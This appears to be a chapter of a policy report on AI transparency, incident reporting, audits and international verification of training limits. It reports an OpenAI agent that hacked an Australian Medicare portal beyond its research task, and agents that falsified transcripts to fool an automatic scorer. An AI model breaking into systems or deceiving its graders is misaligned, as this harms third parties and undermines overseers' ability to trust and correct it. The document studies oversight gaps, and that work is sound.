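OpenAI's response was much slower when the victim did not already know it had been attacked. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from a government health institute. When that failed, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

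OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Four weeks later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed a public mailbox that the agency in charge of Medicare uses for reports of security flaws. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the government's AI safety institute did not hear about the break-in until nine days after the email, when it was already three months old.

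The harm seems to have been limited, as OpenAI told the agency that it had found no sign of access to patient records or personal information. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia would also investigate why its own systems had not detected the break-in. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the break-in and for its response.

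When OpenAI published its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, its security team had known about the Medicare break-in for at least two weeks, but the company had still not told the Australian government. A frank report about one incident is therefore weak evidence that a developer is being open about others.

OpenAI had reasons to notify Hugging Face promptly that did not apply in Australia. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia was looking. The two companies could also compare stolen passwords. The amount of data also slowed the investigation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying that the review covered 50 petabytes. That helps explain why OpenAI took until August to find the break-in, but not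 why it then waited another four weeks. Lehane said the company should have been much faster.

### Published safety reports

Most leading developers publish a report, often called a system card or model card, when they release a new model. It describes the tests they ran, the dangers they looked for and the safeguards they added. Anyone can read it, but the developer decides what to test and which results to include. A developer can publish a report that reveals little about a model's dangers by testing for ones it doesn't expect to find, or by giving the model so little time and so few tools in the tests that it performs badly.

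A developer can also decide that a release doesn't require disclosure. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that it had considered the release experimental.

The bigger gap is that developers publish these reports when they release models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research tool, and the Medicare agent was also internal. No system card OpenAI had issued by June disclosed that either existed. Developers often use their most capable models inside the company first, so the reports arrive too late for dangers that arise in training and testing.

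The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The company earns a point for each item on which its disclosures are specific enough. In the edition of December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The range was very wide:

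| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, so the fall in the average does not by itself prove that developers became more secretive. IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, though IBM does not compete at the frontier and has fewer secrets worth copying. The index also measures disclosure, not safety or accuracy. A company could earn a point for describing its testing in detail even if the tests were poor.

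### Duties to report incidents

A legal duty to report incidents takes away some of a developer's choice about what to disclose. The developer must tell an official about a specific event by a deadline or risk a penalty. The official still depends on the developer to notice the event and decide that the law covers it.

In the United States, these duties come from state laws, and there is no federal equivalent. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026.

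| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as in California | The strictest duties generally start above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Companies covered | Most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | Any size |
| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A summary of the training data |
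| Who hears of incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

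The hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier, which takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would fall just under California's compute threshold and far above Europe's. The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum fine for a single violation is 0.2% of that revenue, so the company may worry less about the fine than about the bad publicity an honest report could bring.

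A voluntary code that accompanies the EU law sets firmer deadlines. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, agree to report the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, deaths within ten and other serious harms within fifteen.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If all these reporting periods had started that day, New York's deadline would have been 15 August, the European code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach 17 August, and California's 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September.

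But California's law probably did not require a report on either case. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The second and third are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if they lead to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The agents that falsified transcripts during ExploitGym come closest to this fourth kind, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. Nobody died or was injured in Australia or at Hugging Face, so the other three categories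 do not apply.

European law has a different gap, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this covers a research model it never intends to sell, even if the model breaks into someone else's computers. The exemption is meant for work inside a laboratory, so that would be a strange reading, but regulators might have to defeat it in court.

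Companies have ways besides definitions to comply with these laws while disclosing little. The reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers or establishes that something has happened, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. OpenAI found the Medicare case only because another incident had made it search old records. A company that didn't want to find incidents could avoid such searches. It could also keep an event labelled "under investigation" for weeks, or describe it so blandly that no official asks about it.

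Another weakness of all three laws is that the developer must report to an authority in California, New York or Europe but has no duty to tell the victim. Even a prompt report to an emergency office in Sacramento would not have helped the Australian agency close the hole in its portal. California also keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised summaries.

Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said in October that his government and others had asked the big AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's Lehane promised to alert affected bodies as soon as the company was confident an incident had occurred. He would not name a deadline, though he said OpenAI supported putting one in law. He explained that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to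 hear at once.

Regulators solved that difficulty some time ago. Under EU cybersecurity rules, operators of important services must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An AI developer could do the same. In the Medicare case, a first message would have needed to include only which server the agent had entered and roughly how. OpenAI's email of 10 September did this in a few sentences.

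### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell outsiders about events that a company has missed, misjudged or concealed. This depends much less on the company's honesty, but it requires an employee who understands the problem, knows where to report it and can bear the consequences.

Employees who speak out without protection can face severe consequences. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after the press reported them.

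SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

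California's special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or handle the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the agents' message board in May might not have qualified. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August would have had trouble arguing that the break-in was a catastrophic risk. Other Californian law protects people who report a legal violation to the authorities, so such an employee would have had some protection, but would probably have needed a lawyer to confirm it.

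A company can follow all of these rules and still learn or reveal little. It can divide the work so that each team sees only a small part, or run an anonymous reporting channel in which a manager acknowledges concerns but does nothing about them. It can also let very few people know about a model, which makes any complaint easy to trace. Only a few OpenAI staff, for example, used the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

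### Official demands for information

A regulator that can demand documents no longer has to wait for the company or an employee to disclose information. The EU's AI Office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation and test results. If those are not enough, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or misleads it, and can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. California's attorney general can sue over violations of SB 53, but the law creates no inspectors. CAISI, the federal testing centre, needs the companies' consent to test their models.

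Australia's experience suggests that compulsion can be useful even when officials direct it at someone other than the AI developer. The dates in the Medicare case became public in such detail because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the government's correspondence and a minister tabled it in parliament on 23 November. Parliament could also question the company. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of a parliamentary committee on AI at a hearing where Anthropic also appeared. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

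A regulator has to know what to ask for. In July no official outside OpenAI had heard of Artifactory, and a general request for "safety documentation" would not have produced the alert log of 27 June. Companies can answer such requests literally, or bury the important page among thousands.

Developers can also have outside experts work for their lawyers. According to OpenAI's report, the company retained its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its legal counsel. American companies often do this because legal privilege protects communications with lawyers, which can keep an expert's findings from courts and regulators. It is a normal precaution for a company that expects lawsuits, and OpenAI later published a long technical account. But if a regulator wanted the experts' own notes, OpenAI might be legally entitled to withhold them.

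### Auditors and the White House Accord

In a third-party audit, an organization that the developer does not control examines the developer's systems or practices. The auditor can read internal records, interview staff and check whether the developer does what it has promised. Audits usually happen at fixed intervals and after the fact, and the public sees at most a summary.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which did become law, only requires them to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

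The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses some of the same issues through promises. Its first deadline, for hiring an external auditor, is 31 December, so by early December it had produced a timetable but no completed audit that the public could judge. A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

The value of the audits will depend on what the companies ask for. The easiest kind checks a company against its own rules, so a developer with weak rules can pass. An auditor might have asked OpenAI in late June whether it monitored its research systems, whether the monitors raised alerts and whether staff responded. OpenAI could have truthfully answered yes to all three. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to pick the alert of 27 June, trace it to the person who let the test continue and ask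 why. Auditors in other industries trace individual cases this way, but it takes time and broad access to records.

A developer can agree to an outside investigation and still hide things by narrowing its scope. METR and Redwood could answer only seven agreed questions, and the agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR had asked for more before the investigation began. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, METR urged companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. One reader on LessWrong wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The board decides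 what to examine, can compel evidence and publishes its conclusions without the airline's approval.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Unlike an auditor who visits once a year, the evaluator can see problems as they develop, including in models the company never releases. The evaluator still has to trust that the company isn't hiding a project or records, but hiding them would require more people to keep quiet.

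In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. No law requires either company to keep its promise, and each can decide how many evaluators to admit, what they may see and whether they may publish.

Those details mattered in the August investigation. METR and Redwood first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have published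 a less accurate account in good faith.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access to its systems. They could request data but not search for it themselves. When they asked when each agent had acted, OpenAI said it could not reconstruct this in the time available, so they estimated the times themselves. A developer that wanted to hide something could welcome evaluators and answer their requests quickly without ever telling them that an important database existed.

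It is uncertain whether an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff saw the message board in May and did not stop the testing, and an outsider with the same information might have made the same mistake. But an evaluator whose only job was to look for such behaviour would not have been trying to finish a test, and could have gone directly to the company's leaders, who did not understand in early July what the agents were doing. The evaluator also needs permission to raise an alarm outside the company if the leaders do nothing, because otherwise the developer gets better advice but nobody else gets more information.

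Evaluators who spend long periods inside an AI company come to share the outlook of the people around them. Regulators who work inside large banks have the same problem, so their supervisors often rotate them. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has an even stronger motive to be agreeable.

### Secrets, security and who pays

Developers object that openness would give away trade secrets. Their training methods are among the most valuable things they own, and a description detailed enough to satisfy an investigator might let a competitor copy them. The usual response is to show some readers more than others. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. METR and Redwood used a similar rule. They tried to agree with OpenAI on wording for each redaction, and they stated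 publicly that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

This works well when the secret has little to do with the danger, but in the Hugging Face case the two were closely connected. One of the passages OpenAI removed to protect its intellectual property gave context about how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI says elsewhere that it trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, the two qualities that made the attack possible. A reader who wants to know whether another company could run into the same problem needs more of that context. A regulator bound by confidentiality could have it without a competitor learning anything. A harder concern to address is that news of a rival's abilities could speed up a race even when it reveals no method.

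The security objection is stronger for some methods than others. A report on how agents broke into a company can show the next attacker how to do it. Security researchers have long dealt with this by telling the maker of faulty software first and publishing later. OpenAI told JFrog, the company behind Artifactory, about the first flaw on 6 July, more than seven weeks before it published its report. It also referred to one affected firm only as "Organization 1", which makes the events little harder to follow.

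Embedded evaluators raise a different security problem, because a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail each additional person with access. The October arrest of an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device suggests that employees already pose this risk. A few vetted evaluators would add little to it if they worked on the company's premises and could not copy the weights. The investigators in August worked at OpenAI's offices and could not run the research model.

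Critics of audits argue that a company will not hire an auditor who is likely to fail it. The standard example is the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned even more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and had approved figures that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors of listed companies and by barring those auditors from selling many other services to the firms they audit. Nothing comparable oversees AI auditors, and the field is so small that the people most able to examine frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them.

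To protect its independence, METR refuses payment for such assessments. But it still depends on OpenAI, which supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by the investigators' estimate, and decides whether to invite them again.

Changing who chooses and pays the auditor looks more promising. Under the White House timetable, each AI company hires its own. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment they published in 2013. Some factories continued to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Others got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Measuring smoke is much simpler than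 judging an AI company, and AI auditors do not yet agree on what to measure. But the economists changed only the auditors' incentives, and a government could do the same for AI without waiting for better tests.

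## How could one state check what another is training?

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would fear that the other was still doing so in secret. Each would therefore want verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement without relying on its word. AI inspectors might first have to find the building where a model is being trained, whereas the scientists who measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 knew where the bomb was.

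A government with billions of dollars to spend can build secret sites, tamper with instruments and tell its engineers to lie. It also will not admit inspectors who could learn how its models work or where its data centres are vulnerable. A useful verification method therefore has to detect cheating by a well-funded state while revealing very little else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks for inspectors: checking that a state's declared AI work is what the state claims, and checking that there is no undeclared work, either inside a known data centre or at a secret one.

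### The traces of a large training run

Secret sites are hard to run because training takes so many chips and so much electricity. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the trillion-weight model described earlier would need. Suppose also that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the run uses only 40% of that capacity because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip then does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site uses about 45 megawatts (MW) day and night for three months, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes.

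A state that wanted to hide the run could change these numbers:

| How the state trains the model | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| One site, a full year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| One site, 90 days, after two years of better algorithms | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Seven sites, 90 days | 4,600 at each | 6 MW at each |
| One site, 90 days, with Nvidia's A100 chips from 2020 | About 100,000 | About 80 MW |

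The row on algorithms uses a historical rate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A compute limit that covers dangerous models today could therefore miss equally dangerous ones two years later.

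The smaller sites are more useful to a state that cheats if outsiders have trouble finding them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest data centre satellites can detect is about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of that size has cooling towers or large water chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. One a tenth of the size has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

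The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, where software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if the figure is roughly right, two years of progress or splitting the training run across seven sites would be enough to hide it from satellites.

Splitting a run across sites makes training less efficient, because the sites must exchange updates to the model over long distances, but researchers are reducing that loss. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat such distributed training as one of the main threats to verification, and warn that inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Older chips are harder to trace because owners bought many of them before anyone thought of keeping a register, but they use more electricity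 for the same work, which makes them easier to detect.

### The main methods

Scher and Thiergart's report and the one by Baker and colleagues cover most of the methods that researchers have proposed:

| Method | What it can detect | How a state could defeat it | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | Smuggling, or using chips sold before the register began | Possible with current technology, but slow to set up |
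| Inspections and cameras | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Keeping the forbidden chips elsewhere | Possible at once, if governments allow it |
| Security features in chips | Where a chip is and what it is running | Stealing the chip's secret key, or hiding a flaw in its design | Basic versions on sale; versions that could resist a state are probably years away |
| Network taps beside chips | Data traffic that does not match the declared work | Tampering, or hiding messages in ordinary traffic | Designs |
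| Power meters and other sensors | Training that the operator has declared as something else | Changing the program so that it draws power differently | Early tests |
| Re-running parts of training | False records of a declared run | Writing code that passes the check but does something else | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large undeclared sites | Using small sites, or disguising the cooling | In use, but weak below about 10 MW |
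| Intelligence | Secret projects of any size | Tight secrecy and false leads | In use, but hard to show to others |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Employing a few loyal people | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |

The methods near the top of the table depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow. Besides TSMC, inspectors would mainly have to watch the three firms that supply the chips' fast memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. They would need the same access in China, which is building its own supply chain.

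The register would still have to cover chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. No single government is likely to hold all of those, but one that wanted to cheat would need only about 3% of them for the run in the worked example.

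Electricity records can narrow the search. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, and at least 10,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW. A government could also order local electricity companies to falsify the records they provide.

### Checking what the chips are doing

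Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are running. Most proposals would allow a state to serve a finished model to customers, but training a new one on the same chips might break the agreement.

Inspectors could rule out a forbidden run without identifying every job. In "compute accounting", a data centre lists all its work, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days, and the run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.9 million. If inspectors can confirm 7 million, the remaining 2 million are too few for that run. But under the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty, a forbidden run would need only 29,000 chip-days, or 0.3% of the total. Inspectors are unlikely to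 know how efficiently each job uses its chips to that level of precision, and Baker and colleagues list better estimates of this efficiency among the open problems.

An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. The inspector can pick two successive copies at random, start from the earlier one, repeat the declared steps with the declared data and see whether the result matches the later one. This can expose a false record with a fraction of the computation needed for the whole run. However, the inspector needs access to the model and its data, so Scher and Thiergart would carry out the check in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Repeating a large calculation also doesn't always give exactly the same result, so inspectors would have to tolerate small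 differences that a cheat might exploit.

Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but a chatbot's answers are only short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At the speed used above, one group would need about 60 years to complete the run of 10²⁶ operations but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴, so a stricter limit would require smaller groups or additional checks. This approach needs little new technology, but training methods that exchange less data would weaken it.

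A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But a thief who copied the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers could fake its location by sending the answers from somewhere else. The maker might also have built in a hidden weakness, so China would hesitate to trust security features from Nvidia, and the United States would hesitate to trust Huawei's.

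Separate devices beside the chips avoid part of this problem, because both governments can examine them before use. One such device is a secure processor that compares a chip's memory with its declared work. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years. But in April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded that international proposals depend on technology that does not exist in a form suitable for enforcing them.

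For now, inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology by spending more time on site, counting chips and watching them through cameras. That would also give them more opportunities to learn secrets, so governments that want less intrusive inspections have a reason to pay for the technology.

### People who know about a secret project

A secret training run needs engineers, builders and electricians as well as chips. Any of these workers might reveal it, and interviewers who question several of them separately might notice that their stories conflict. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology and can uncover projects too small for satellites to find. They work less well if a government can limit the secret to a few loyal people or threaten the families of those who know.

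Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders at another country's AI projects, or intercept their messages, without that government's consent. But an agency that shows its evidence may expose its source, and without the evidence other countries have little reason to believe the agency. A government could therefore be sure that its rival was cheating and still be unable to persuade its allies.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think any one of these could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it, but that several together would cover each other's weak points. Even if each layer had only a 30% chance of catching a cheat, six fully independent layers would have an 88% chance between them. In practice, some failures would affect several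 layers at once. For example, sensors and network taps at declared sites would all miss a secret site.

### Tests and prototypes in 2026

Researchers made the most visible progress in 2026 on recognising training from electricity use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes measurements of a single Nvidia H200 chip as it trained models, ran finished ones and did work unrelated to AI. Software distinguished training from the other two with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. The moment when the program updates the model's weights made training stand out.

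An accuracy of 97% leaves many errors at the scale of a data centre. If 3% of readings were wrong, a site with 10,000 chips on permitted work would produce about 300 false alarms at each inspection. Repeating the readings would remove many of these, but would help less against an operator deliberately disguising the work. The researchers tried four ways of making training look like ordinary use, but they say this was not a full test against a determined cheat.

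Their method needs a meter on the power supply. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, which is cheaper and reveals nothing about the model's weights or data. But an operator can fake those readings or replay old ones. The project has published its code and invited others to try to defeat its method. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses the harder case of a whole building, where one main job runs alongside many smaller ones, but its power readings come from a mathematical model.

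*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the declared work without showing them to the inspectors.

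The inspectors would need to check only a small sample of records. If an operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data had passed through the cables. The device would make it much harder to send out a secretly trained model, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Even if it worked, the developers would have to show that it could withstand attacks by a government's best engineers.

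### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which governments would use nearly all these methods at once. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders have argued that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

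Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. A technical body would keep the registers, organise inspections and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. These are the main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
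| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Only with approved techniques and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without permission |
| Keeping computing power greater than that of 16 H100 chips together | Only at a declared site that inspectors monitor |

The ban would cover models well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took three times as much compute as the draft allows. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms would make any fixed limit weaker over time. Other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations.

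The low limit makes cheating harder to detect. About 320 of the chips in the worked example could do 10²⁴ operations in 90 days using less than half a megawatt, so satellites are unlikely to find such a site. The draft therefore relies on the 16-chip rule, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit. Twenty groups of that size could reach it in about five weeks if they worked together without losing speed. To prevent this, the draft treats connected chips as a single cluster and bans research on training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues admit that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

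Each country would have 120 days to find its chip clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register, which it would update at least every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. Private companies could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were being used for, the operator would have to switch them off.

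The draft also restricts research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that might break the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so they think inspectors could feasibly track many of the most important ones.

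A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the Council can order an inspection only if all its members agree, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, though no member country has ever requested one.

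A country accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council can then demand closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, but again only if both powers agree. If they don't, the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" on its own, as long as it has credible evidence and the action is proportionate. These actions range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member taking action must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

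The final safeguard for the two most important members is therefore the threat of sabotage, much as it is under MAIM. The draft improves on MAIM by giving both sides inspections and a chance to explain before anyone attacks. But China might break a promise not to retaliate if the United States struck a Chinese data centre.

A country could leave after a year's notice, but only if it first gave up or permanently disabled its large chip clusters. Neither the United States nor China is likely to do that voluntarily. Scher and colleagues themselves mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

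### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues concede that neither power was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement, but expect leaders to change their minds if they come to understand the danger. They also describe a gradual route that starts with joint declarations, followed by secure communication channels, confidential reports on advanced systems and tests of verification methods. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles an early step on this route, but Trump's promise not to put "on brakes" suggests that the later steps are a long way off.

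Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because developers cannot predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, inspectors would have to police how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which is much harder. Governments may also build secret data centres in the meantime. This is a good argument for preparing verification early, but a less convincing one for stopping now, because the case for stopping also depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

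The ban on research may be the hardest part to defend, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They argue that limits on compute would not last without it. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result to about a seventh, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. But the ban would be among the hardest rules to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that governments could misuse the methods for checking such a ban, and that publishing those methods could help people evade the ban.

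Monitoring researchers and computers could also strengthen authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, but think uncontrolled development is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That comparison depends on superintelligence being achievable fairly soon. If it isn't, the public would have accepted surveillance for little benefit. Baker and colleagues reduce the risk by requiring several parties to approve any chip shutdown. They also limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas monitoring under the draft begins just above 16 chips.

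Critics may say that the draft is too permissive because it leaves the chips in place. A country that broke the agreement could start training at once, while one without chips might need a decade or more to build the necessary industry. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and hope that inspections and the threat of force would be enough to prevent violations.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models mathematically how this problem could grow. If countries keep adding chips during a pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, so other countries have less time to respond. In one example, an agreement remains worthwhile for both sides for only 18.9 months. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it illustrates why the draft lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The Council would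 also need American and Chinese agreement to set that limit.

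## Can knowing more about a competitor raise the risk?

Inspections would tell each government more about its rival, which is useful if the rival is holding back. But a government that learns its rival is only just behind might respond by cutting its own safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which teams race to create the first powerful AI.

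### A race between two teams

Each team starts with a random capability, c, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with e = 1 (full enmity), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

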